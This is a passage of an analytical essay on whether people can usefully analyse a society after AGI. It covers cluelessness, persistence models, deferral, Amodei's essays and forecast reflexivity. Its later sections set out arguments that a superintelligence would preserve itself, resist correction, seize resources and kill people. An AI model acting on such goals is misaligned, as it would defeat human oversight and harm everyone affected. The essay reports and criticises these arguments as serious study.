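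Another reply is that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen outcomes, yet nobody concludes that such decisions are hopeless. DiGiovanni accepts this but proposes that people become clueless when the comparison between their options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill the gaps in their model. He thinks buying a present for an old friend is safely below this threshold and improving the universe is far above it.

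Critics of the normative premise think it sets too high a standard, since a beginner at chess can have a good reason to defend her king without any idea of what a grandmaster would play. But her reason is good because many thousands of games have shown that players with exposed kings tend to lose, and nobody has comparable experience of shaping a civilisation of superintelligences. The example works better for modest questions where there is past evidence, such as the effects of a land tax.

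Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that an online competition in August 2026 attracted 76 essays responding to the argument. Elliott Thornley won by arguing that even someone with conflicting estimates can sometimes rule out an act. Suppose a planner takes two forecasts seriously and cannot rank them. Policy A scores +10 on the first forecast and −10 on the second, policy B does the reverse, and policy C scores −1 on both. She cannot rank C against A or B. But if she tosses a coin to choose between A and B, her expected score is 0 on both forecasts, which is better than C's −1. She therefore has a reason not to choose C, although she is still clueless about whether A or B is better.

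Magnus Vinding objected to a rule under which one disagreeing estimate in the set is enough to replace a clear verdict with no verdict. He proposed degrees of preference instead. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, which shared second place with Vinding's entry, recommends setting aside the people for whom we cannot tell which act is better and deciding by the interests of those for whom we can. DiGiovanni liked the method but doubted that it would give much guidance. Bednets are probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance between these effects is as unclear as before.

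The three judges said the essays had not changed their minds significantly, and they withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. This isn't strong evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, his conclusion covers more than the world after AGI. It applies to donating bednets as much as to a treaty on superintelligence, and it supports silence no more than study, because staying silent also has unknown consequences. But it applies only to people who want to compare total effects on everyone forever. DiGiovanni says other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. A finance ministry that wants its own citizens to have an income in 2045 has a limited aim. Its officials can claim to be below his threshold, but that claim weakens the more AGI changes the economy.

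### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen argued more briefly for a similar view of the evidence in his blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which recommended "radical agnosticism" about whether AI will destroy humanity. He thought that people today know as little about what will follow AI as people at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era knew about what would follow those changes, so every specific scenario is unlikely. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning about an unknown future, because he thought that destruction is easier to imagine than creation and that people who discuss such a future for long enough become pessimistic. He concluded that AI development should go ahead, though he supported work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

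A few days later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would treat their uncertainty about what would happen as a reason to relax. He added that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of about 50 per cent, so a person who gives extinction a very low probability must be relying on something besides ignorance.

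Alexander is right that uncertainty does not favour any one course. But neither he nor Cowen can get a useful probability from ignorance alone. Alexander's 50 per cent has the problem of the red book, because it depends on listing only extinction and survival when one could just as well list extinction, stagnation, dictatorship and prosperity. Cowen's remark that every specific scenario is unlikely has the same weakness, because a hundred unlikely routes to disaster may together be likely.

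Cowen's other reasons were that a rival such as China would build the technology if the United States held back, and that societies had gained from earlier inventions that nobody could foresee. These may be good reasons, but they are claims about what AI will do to power and prosperity. Anyone who relies on them is analysing the world after AGI a little, so someone who wants to be agnostic about that world has to be agnostic about these claims too. People who want to stop have the same problem, because ignorance doesn't show that a pause would be safe. A pause would also have consequences that nobody can foresee.

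### Do the effects last?

A different doubt is that even if people can tell good effects from bad ones, the effects will disappear before they amount to much. This doubt threatens longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts affect the very long-run future. Tarsney (2023) models it in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the model compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in developing countries buys an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on research to prevent pandemics buys a small chance of averting a catastrophe from which civilisation would never recover. That benefit could last for a very long time, but later events might cancel it. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, without the research, a new civilisation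 might arise on the ruins of the old one and leave the world in much the same place. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", exogenous because the original act does not cause them.

If the chance of such an event is r in every year, the effect lasts 1/r years on average.

| Yearly chance that something cancels the effect | Average duration | Chance that the effect survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|
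| 20% | 5 years | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 2% | 50 years | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% |

An effect worth v a year is therefore worth about v/r in total, or p × v/r if the act has probability p of producing it. The duration matters as much as the yearly benefit, so if r falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the act becomes twenty times as valuable.

Much of the dispute about whether to analyse a post-AGI society now is about how AGI would change r, the chance that an effect is cancelled in a given year. Suppose AGI caused ten years' worth of ordinary change every year. An effect that used to have a 2 per cent chance of being cancelled each year would then have a chance of 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. It would last between five and six years on average, instead of fifty. A pension reform would soon be obsolete, and planners might reasonably leave the subject alone.

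Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could do the opposite. In the past, regimes and values have changed because rulers died, successors disagreed, followers forgot or reinterpreted what the founders wanted, and rivals invaded. An institution that ran on AGI could avoid most of these causes of change. It could store a detailed statement of its goals in many places and correct copying errors, as computers already do with data. It could consult AI systems that understood those goals, check the systems against one another and restore an earlier version if one of them drifted. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no opponent could remove it. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. For the effect of founding it to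 last a million years on average, r would have to be one in a million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI would make such an institution technically feasible, not that anyone will create one.

Lock-in could also follow upheaval. Suppose r is 20 per cent for ten years and then falls to 0.1 per cent for good. An effect has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving the first decade, but if it does, it lasts another thousand years on average. The overall average is about 112 years, more than twice the fifty years it would have lasted without AGI. So even if most of what people do now about the world after AGI has no lasting effect, the work could on average matter more than the same work in calmer times.

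r can differ from one effect to another, which the averages don't show. A regime that preserved its founders' values for a million years would protect whatever agreed with those values and might eliminate everything else. Such lock-in would be the nullifying event for most school reforms, charities and small languages. An analyst therefore has to ask which present choices would affect what such a regime preserves. A law about who may give orders to the most powerful AI systems is more likely to do so than a change in the school-leaving age.

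Tarsney finds that the case for acting on the long-run future looks strong if one simply maximises expected value, and stronger still if civilisation keeps growing. In one of his two models, civilisation expands through space and its value grows roughly with the cube of time. The total then scales with 1/r^4, so making r ten times smaller makes the act 10,000 times more valuable. But Tarsney also warns that the result may rest on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that r is 2 per cent, and gives a 1 per cent chance to a lock-in that makes r one in a million. The average duration is then just over 10,000 years, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent possibility. Some people will accept that, while others will think something has gone wrong with the method.

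Even an effect that lasts may be impossible to predict. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) therefore discounts future benefits for ignorance. Past trends help to predict what a policy will do only while the current "epistemic regime" continues, meaning that the future is still enough like the past. If p is the probability that the regime survives another year, a benefit t years away gets the weight p^t. At 98 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away gets a weight of 36 per cent, though the people who receive it matter as much as anyone alive today. A nuclear war would end the regime, and a sufficiently disruptive AGI presumably would too. It is quite possible that AGI would make the effects of present choices last much longer, giving people more reason to care about those choices, while also making the effects much harder to predict and the choices harder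 to make well.

### The case for leaving it until later

Deferral means leaving a question to later people or AI systems that are likely to answer it better. Its supporters accept that questions about a post-AGI society have answers and argue only that we should wait, whereas others think nobody can know anything about such a society.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known proposal of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction and keep it low. It would then enter a "long reflection", taking as long as it needed to work out what sort of future is worth having before doing anything large and irreversible. The argument for waiting is that moral opinion has changed a great deal. An assembly that settled humanity's goals forever in 1800 would probably have got some of them badly wrong, and people today have little reason to think that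 their own goals are final. Humanity would also lose very little by waiting a few centuries, compared with the billions of years that might follow.

It would be hard to keep everyone waiting, however. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that some government or company stopped waiting, the long reflection would last fifty years on average. For it to last a thousand years on average, the annual chance would have to be about 0.1 per cent. Robin Hanson has objected that only a very strong world government could hold everybody back for so long. Such a government might become the permanent regime that the reflection was supposed to prevent.

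Another option is to build AI that is both highly capable and aligned, and then ask it. If AI can do a century of research in a decade, then ten years of human work on the law of outer space might take one year with its help. If AGI arrives in ten years, people who wait for it would finish one year later than people who start now. That delay seems worth accepting for a better answer, and the people who waited could have spent the ten years on something urgent.

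This argument holds only if someone able to answer the question exists before the answer is needed, nobody has settled the matter in the meantime, and the people in charge want to ask and are willing to listen. For example, a dictator may have an honest and brilliant adviser but no interest in the adviser's views on dictatorship.

### What cannot wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a detailed case against leaving everything to later AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 5 per cent. They expect a century of technological progress within a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even if AI systems never get better at improving themselves. That decade would bring a series of what they call grand challenges, including new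 weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave many of these problems to aligned superintelligence, but not all. Some will arrive before superintelligence. For instance, AI that can help design a weapon may come years before AI that can work out how to govern such weapons. Other problems can be solved only early. At present no country or company can be sure of winning, so all of them have some reason to agree in advance that no winner may take everything. Once one of them is clearly going to win, it no longer has that reason, and even excellent advice from a superintelligence would not restore it.

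This weakens the arithmetic about space law. The extra year does little harm if the law is a technical puzzle. But if it is a bargain among rivals, a better draft in the eleventh year achieves nothing once one of them has claimed the best resources. *AGI and Lock-In* implies that an early claim might never lapse, which would make the delay more harmful.

Critics object that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume alignment will succeed. One critic, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent, argues that nobody has shown that aligning a superintelligence is possible even in principle. Nearly all the other challenges arise only if humans stay in control. On this view, planning for those challenges distracts from the only measure that would help, which is to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

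Moorhouse answered that a risk which would ruin everything else does not automatically deserve all the effort. He compared a pessimist who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent with an optimist who puts it at 1 per cent. All else being equal, the pessimist should value work on preventing takeover 60 times as highly as the optimist does. But she should still value work on the other challenges about 0.4 times as highly (40/99), because they matter in the 40 per cent of cases without a takeover. By the same arithmetic, the critic at 90 per cent should value that work about a tenth as highly as the optimist does.

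The reply rebuts the claim that preparation is pointless, but it doesn't show that the division of effort is right. That also depends on how much each kind of work can achieve and how many people are already doing it. The objection weakens the case for deferral more than the case for preparation. A treaty on space resources might have some value even if alignment proves very difficult, for instance by slowing a race, whereas a plan to ask aligned AI is useless without aligned AI. Failed alignment would also defeat a human regime's plan to lock in its own values through AGI, because the regime would need systems that reliably obeyed it. However, an AI that had seized control might lock in its own goals.

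How much can wait therefore depends on which of these views one holds.

| View | What can wait | What cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection (Ord) | What the best future would be, and what to do with the resources of space | Survival, and preventing anyone from making an irreversible choice first |
| Asking aligned AI | Most scientific, legal and moral questions | Alignment, and who may instruct the AI |
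| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Problems that arise late and stay solvable | Early weapons, seizures of power, claims in space, the treatment of digital minds |
| Doubt that alignment is possible | Nearly everything about a prosperous post-AGI society | Whether to build superintelligence at all |
| Cowen's agnosticism | Detailed scenarios | Practical work on alignment, and keeping up with rivals |
| DiGiovanni's unawareness | Impartial reasons do not settle what can wait | Duties that do not depend on total consequences, such as honesty |

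Whether one question can wait may depend on how people answer another. It seems that almost everyone in the table could leave pensions until later, because a parliament can change the rates every year, but this requires the parliament to keep answering to the people who draw the pensions. Governments have usually needed their citizens' work and taxes, and a state that lived on the output of machines might need them much less. If that need is what makes governments listen, people cannot put off the rules about who controls the machines, even if they leave pension rates until later.

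## Reasons for silence other than unpredictability

Someone may believe that questions about a post-AGI society have answers that matter today and still prefer not to discuss them in public. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes how good life could become in the five to ten years after what he calls "powerful AI". He first gives four reasons why he and his company had mostly talked about the risks instead.

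### Amodei's four reasons

Amodei's first reason for saying little about AI's benefits was that talking about its risks would change more. He thought market forces would deliver AI and many of its benefits whatever anyone said, whereas the risks depended on what people did. This justifies silence only about outcomes that will happen on their own. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he wrote that people would probably have to fight for a good economic outcome. By his own standard, he had more reason to write about who will own the machines than about medical advances, which he covered in much more detail.

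He also wanted to avoid looking like a propagandist. When the head of an AI company describes AI's benefits, listeners may suspect him of advertising or of distracting them from the dangers. This is a good reason for him to keep quiet, and for readers to be wary when he doesn't, but it doesn't apply to an economist who owns no shares in the industry. It also gives a company no reason to avoid doing the analysis. Warnings can be advertisements too, since a product that might overturn the economy sounds powerful.

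Amodei disliked how grandly many leaders of AI companies, and many public figures who warn about AI, talk about the post-AGI world, like prophets leading their people to salvation. Most of this complaint is about tone, but he also thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, which concerns content. An account of post-AGI society in which one company makes all the decisions leaves out voters, courts and rival firms. Its author should include them, which takes more analysis.

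His last reason was "sci-fi" baggage. People who discuss radical futures often bring in uploaded minds (human minds running as software), space travel and a cyberpunk mood. Amodei thought that this mood carried unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and put most people off, not that such things are impossible. His objection counts only against a style. A writer who thinks uploaded minds are likely but leaves them out because they sound silly will mislead readers about the future he expects. Amodei departed from his own advice near the end of the essay by discussing a science fiction novel by Iain M. Banks, and he conceded in a footnote that few other kinds of writing explore the future so ambitiously. Embarrassment may keep other people quiet too. The computer scientist David Duvenaud has remarked that even experts' speculation about this subject looks amateurish.

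Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need something to hope for as well as something to fear. He also thought a concrete vision helps discussion more than a heavily hedged one, even if most of its details turn out wrong.

### What he said about work

None of the four reasons explains why the essay has so little about the economy. Amodei wrote that the section on it was short because of "a lack of clear answers". He called the question of how people will find meaning and an income "fuzzier and harder to predict in advance" than his other subjects, because societies tend to settle such matters slowly and without central direction.

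He did make a few claims. He expected people to keep useful jobs for a while, perhaps even a little past the arrival of powerful AI. In the long run, he thought, AI would become so capable and so cheap that the present economic system would no longer make sense. He mentioned several possible replacements: a large universal basic income, a capitalist economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a science fiction novel by Cory Doctorow.

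Amodei returned to the subject at much greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wrote the 38-page sequel partly to provoke a public debate. He repeated his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He proposed tracking job losses in real time, finding new roles for employees instead of laying them off, and taxing the gains progressively. He wrote that no one can predict the future with complete confidence, "but we have to do the ...".

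However, Amodei described all these measures as ways to buy time, because he expected AI to be able to do everything in the end. In 2024 he had left the final arrangement open. In 2026 he hoped that people could by then use AI to restructure markets in ways that work for everyone. But he also feared that wealth might become so concentrated that a small group would effectively control government policy. Such a group might use AI to restructure markets for its own benefit.

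### A disclaimer and a limit of scope

OpenAI was much briefer. According to Heise's *Investments are donations*, its website told investors that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as a donation. OpenAI also warned them that it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", in the wording given in NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*. Other warnings were more ordinary, such as that the company put its mission before profit and might never make a profit.

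A company writes such a notice partly to protect itself from disappointed investors, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed about money. The investors do not seem to have taken it literally. NDTV reports that SoftBank led a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, and few people would invest at that price if they expected shares to become meaningless. The notice gives OpenAI a reason not to promise returns, but that is no reason to avoid studying what role money would have after AGI. A company that is trying to build AGI and doesn't know the answer has more reason than most to find out.

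Genewein and colleagues limit the scope of *From AGI to ASI* to technology. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold every year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They expect such cheap mental work to affect jobs, education and politics even if the best systems stopped improving. But they leave out legal and regulatory constraints. They also leave out how the AI systems would organise themselves and how thriving humans would fit into a world of superintelligences, though they call the second question even more important and more difficult than the first.

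This limit is not an argument against the analysis, which other people at Google DeepMind have attempted. But a division of labour requires somebody to do the other part. Genewein and colleagues call for a large effort across many disciplines, and in 2024 Amodei wanted experts in economics, international relations and other fields to write a better version of his essay. If those specialists also decide that the question is outside their competence, it will go unanswered even though everyone has acted reasonably.

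### The case against speculative ethics

The fullest academic argument for holding back came from a debate about nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised colleagues who worked out the ethics of technologies that did not exist. They argued that if some technology became possible, then it would have a consequence that demanded attention now. He thought that by the time readers reached the "then", they had stopped treating the technology as a mere possibility. In one of his examples, it may be true that if people could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment would be like murder. Somebody then shortens this to the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is an accomplice to murder.

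Writers can easily make the same mistake about AGI. One might say that if AGI can do every job, most people will lose their wages, and a page later ask how the jobless majority should spend its days, as if the job losses were certain. Writers can avoid this by repeating the condition, or at least remembering it, so this part of Nordmann's argument is an objection to careless writing.

He also argued that ethical concern is scarce and should not be wasted on incredible futures when present developments need it. This counts against doing the analysis at all, because a year that a philosopher spends on post-AGI property law is a year not spent on present problems, even if she never publishes the result. Sarma and colleagues report a similar argument about policy, that resources devoted to speculative scenarios are unavailable for present problems. They add that the harms of regulating too early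 are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about scarcity in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured worry, however, and do not show that a ministry can hire staff to plan for AGI without taking them from other work. Nordmann's argument is therefore stronger for budgets and careers than for public concern.

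Rebecca Roache, then a philosopher at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thought we should prioritise problems by how much value is at stake, not by whether they are present or likely. On this view, a 5 per cent chance that 100 million people lose their livelihoods deserves about as much attention as the certainty that five million will, if attention would help equally in both cases.

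But if the 5 per cent is a guess, a philosopher can justify studying almost any subject by imagining large enough stakes. Roache is right that an issue's remoteness does not settle whether to study it, but her rule helps little when nobody can estimate the probability or say whether study would do any good. The rule works better for AGI than it would have for most of the technologies that worried Nordmann, because forecasters publish competing estimates of when AGI will arrive. Those estimates don't give the probability that any particular kind of society will follow.

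In *From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology* (2010), Armin Grunwald, who directs a German institute for technology assessment, agreed that reflection on remote possibilities cannot provide ethical advice for concrete decisions. But he thought it was still philosophically useful, because it could clarify concepts and examine the visions of the future that already influence public debate. Philosophers do not need a forecast to ask, for example, whether a task loses its meaning when a machine can do it better. Amodei thought it does not, because most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. Philosophers can test that argument against the lives of amateur musicians today.

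Grunwald's answer removes most of the conflict. Speculation is still open to criticism when an author presents it as advice, or when it takes money or time that would do more good elsewhere. His point about existing visions has also become more relevant, because AI companies now raise money by describing the future they intend to build. Examining those descriptions is therefore work on a present problem.

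### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can change what it predicts, which social scientists call reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts about AGI attract money and talent and may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They use Moore's law as an example of how the effect can be helpful. The law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the whole industry used for planning. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace.

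As an invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of entry-level office jobs will disappear by 2031 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that nervous employers cut a further 0.4 percentage points for every point in a published forecast. If an economist forecasts *f* per cent, losses will be 30 + 0.4*f* per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent would lead to losses of 42 per cent, so it would be too low. A forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, but publishing it would have caused the loss of a fifth of all entry-level office jobs.

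In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. The outcome must stay within fixed limits, as a percentage does, and must vary continuously with the forecast. Reflexivity therefore doesn't make accurate public forecasts impossible. But an accurate forecast isn't always the most useful one. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the jobs would go without a warning, and that the government saves half a point for each point in the forecast. A forecast of 60 per cent then leads to losses of 30 per cent. The economist looks foolish, but her forecast has saved more jobs than the accurate forecast of 40 per cent would have.

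Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the forecast affects the outcome. If parliament acts only when forecast losses are above 40 per cent, and losses are 20 per cent when it acts and 60 per cent when it doesn't, every published number will be wrong. An economist can instead publish both figures with their conditions.

The forecast that nobody can stop the development of AI may help to make itself true. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. A company that believes this sees little point in stopping, and when it carries on, its rivals have more evidence that nobody will stop. The forecast may have been true before anyone published it, but it becomes harder to avoid the outcome when the head of a leading company endorses the forecast.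 Amodei's essay also criticised the belief that doom is inevitable as "self-fulfilling", and that criticism could apply to his own claim about the race.

AI systems also learn from texts about themselves, which adds a further complication. Amodei suggested that the many stories about AI rebelling against humanity might lead a model to rebel by shaping its expectations about its own behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some experimental support. It found that training language models on extra documents about misbehaving AI made them misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI made them misbehave less. These models were far smaller than the leading ones. If the effect also holds for leading models, it is a reason to be careful about what goes into training data, which developers can filter without asking everyone else to stop writing.

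Reflexivity can be a reason to withhold a particular forecast or to publish it in another form. It is not a reason to avoid the analysis, because nobody can tell whether a forecast would help or harm without first working out how people would respond to it. Keeping the results private also has drawbacks. A company that kept its conclusions about life after AGI to itself could prepare while everyone else was unprepared, and outsiders could not find its mistakes.

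### What silence costs

Executives who worry about sounding like propagandists will speak less than those who don't. If enough careful people withdraw, the public will hear mainly from enthusiasts and people with something to sell. Amodei described something similar among those who warn about AI. He thought that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their language, reminiscent of religion or science fiction, had made a backlash inevitable. This was only his impression, and he has an interest in the dispute. But if he is right, more measured people might have done some good by speaking up more.

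In the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the Singularity "the Spike", warned that people who put off the analysis because the subject seemed too frightening or too silly would lose the chance to keep control of events. This is a greater harm than the one Sandberg had complained of, which was that appeals to unpredictability shut down discussion. Fear and ridicule are not evidence about whether the analysis would succeed, so Broderick's warning is a fair answer to anyone who stays silent only because of them.

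It does not show that analysis would succeed. People who can influence events must also know which actions to take, and someone who is clueless about the long-run effects of every policy will say that they don't. Broderick was also writing about the path to the Spike. He allowed that after it, perhaps none of the lessons of history would offer any guidance except the rules of game theory and the laws of physics.

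## What physics, economics and the goals of agents imply

People who hope to analyse a post-AGI society usually begin with Broderick's two exceptions, physics and game theory. They argue that such a society will face constraints that people already understand, though some are much firmer than others. A claim about the speed of light requires almost no assumptions about society, a claim about which of two agents will get its way requires several, and a claim about wages requires a model of the whole economy.

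### What no machine can do

In the 1998 debate, Nielsen argued that people can discover the limits of a future technology without knowing how it will work. Even if superintelligence could do everything that physics allows, he said, people would still have to work out what that is. They already know some of the answer. Physicists have strong reasons to think that nobody will ever signal faster than light, because anyone who could do so could also send messages into the past. In 1982 researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only equations that physicists had known since the 1920s.

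He also gave an example from computer science, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. It asks what a circuit will output when the description of the circuit is far shorter than the circuit itself. The work grows exponentially with the length of the description. If each extra symbol doubles the work, a description of 300 symbols needs about 10^90 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Nielsen wrote that this was proven for quantum computers too. Most researchers believe it, but the proof covers only ordinary ones.)

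Such results imply little about society unless combined with facts about distance and energy. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. A mind on Mars that thought a thousand times faster than a person would wait the equivalent of four days for an answer from Earth, even when the planets were closest. Settlements on Mars would either make most of their own decisions or leave their fastest minds waiting most of the time. This would be true whether the settlers lived in a democracy, a dictatorship or a collective of identical agents.

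Energy limits growth in a similar way. Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed the energy in that sunlight in a little over twelve years. At 2 per cent growth a year, it would take about 430 years. An economy that grew explosively would therefore soon have to find energy elsewhere or get far more value from each unit. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, accept that output cannot become infinite, as it does in some growth models, but they assume that energy will not hold growth back before then. Trammell and Korinek likewise think that a hard limit on natural resources is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Physics therefore rules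 out endless explosive growth on Earth, but it allows an economy thousands of times larger than today's, and it doesn't determine who would benefit.

### Predicting the winner

As the rating gap between two chess players widens, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the winning moves become harder for the weaker player to foresee. A player rated *d* points below her opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. That is about 0.09 points at a gap of 400 and about 0.01 at a gap of 800.

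In 1998, Yudkowsky expected nearly all reasoning about life after the Singularity to fail. He later became the best-known user of the chess argument, which supports claims about the end state. The argument is that if a superintelligence is far better than its opponents at getting what it wants, it will probably succeed.

But chess makes the argument look easier than it is. The rules give the two players opposite goals and equal forces. An engine that starts without its queen and both rooks will lose to a competent amateur, however well it plays. Anyone who applies the argument to a superintelligence has to show that it has a goal, that the goal conflicts with what people want, and that its skill outweighs any advantages people start with.

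In 1998 Bostrom tried to predict what the goal would be with his "track hypothesis". Because people would create the superintelligences or become them, they could influence what those minds valued. He thought that a superintelligence would keep its basic values and would have the technology to make the world fit them. A forecaster would then need to work out only what the most influential people were likely to value when the first superintelligence appeared. Each plausible answer defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible, such as his universe full of pleasure. Once events were on a track towards one of these attractors, they would continue until they reached it.

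Bostrom was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction fits many possible futures, because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal of that kind.

The track hypothesis depends on several conditions. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake might give a superintelligence goals that nobody intended, but he treated this as the exception. He said the only implausible thing about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches was that anyone would choose to build it. The hypothesis also works best if one set of values wins outright. If several agents with different values bargained, the result might be a compromise that was nobody's ideal. Bostrom expected economic reasoning to predict some of what competing agents would do, but that is a different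 method. He also conceded that someone who knew the winning value might still be unable to work out what the universe would look like.

### From goals to extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that Bostrom's exception is the normal case. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody knows exactly what it will end up pursuing. Evolution similarly shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to want strange things that its makers never intended.

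They don't claim to know what those things would be, but they argue that nearly any goal would give a superintelligence a use for the matter and energy that people live on, and a reason to stop people from interfering. In their view, it would win the resulting conflict and everyone would die. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Their prediction depends on the goal hardly mattering, whereas Bostrom's in 1998 depended on knowing which goal a superintelligence would have.

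The argument therefore depends mostly on the step from "nearly any goal" to "takes what people need". Philosophers call the idea behind this step instrumental convergence. In the version that Growiec and Prettner adopt, an AI with any open-ended final goal will also try to preserve itself and its goals, acquire resources, become more efficient and improve its knowledge and technology. The open-ended condition matters a great deal, because a system whose only goal is to complete one tax return correctly would gain little from acquiring more resources.

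Philosophers who have tried to prove the idea have found weaker support than its defenders need. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found some tendency to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep options open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney reached a more mixed result in 2025. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might predict little, because one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that has a good chance of taking nearly all power, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

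MacAskill objected to an earlier step, arguing that developers, unlike evolution, can watch an AI system in many situations and correct it repeatedly, and that a system with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily want to seize the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction works only while the system is too weak to resist. They add that the first system strong enough to take over would also be the first real test, and nobody could repeat it. Growiec and Prettner accept this reply. It is convincing if the strong system differs greatly from the weak ones before it, but less so if capabilities rise in small steps and each system resembles the last.

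Another objection is that even a slight concern for people might lead a superintelligence to spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky answered that a man with $170 billion does not hand $77 to everyone who asks, though $77 is about as small a share of his fortune as the Earth's share of sunlight. His answer is a reason to doubt that small favours happen automatically. But rich men do give money away, and the answer doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no concern for people.

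So the chess argument supports well the claim that people would probably lose an all-out conflict with a far more capable agent that isn't badly handicapped. But nearly all the disagreement is about whether such a conflict would occur, and the comparison with chess doesn't help answer that.

### One technology and a great deal of social science

Hanson had answered Vinge's image of a wall with one of a fog, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he tried to see into the fog. He assumed a single new technology, the ability to scan a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. He called the model an "em", short for emulation. An em would think and feel much as the original person did, but it could run faster or slower, and anyone with the file could copy it. Hanson then applied standard results from economics and the other social sciences to a society of ems, much as he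 might have to a foreign country.

His derivation of wages is the simplest. Suppose, using invented figures, that an em lawyer earns $100 an hour and the computer, energy and cooling she needs cost $2. People can profit by copying her, or ems of their own, until competition pushes the wage close to $2. Thomas Malthus had argued that human populations grow until most people earn barely enough to live on. Copying an em takes far less time than raising a child, so ems would reach that point much sooner. Employers would want copies of the people who did each job best, and Hanson expected most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans and to spend most of their waking hours at work. Ordinary humans would have to live on whatever they owned.

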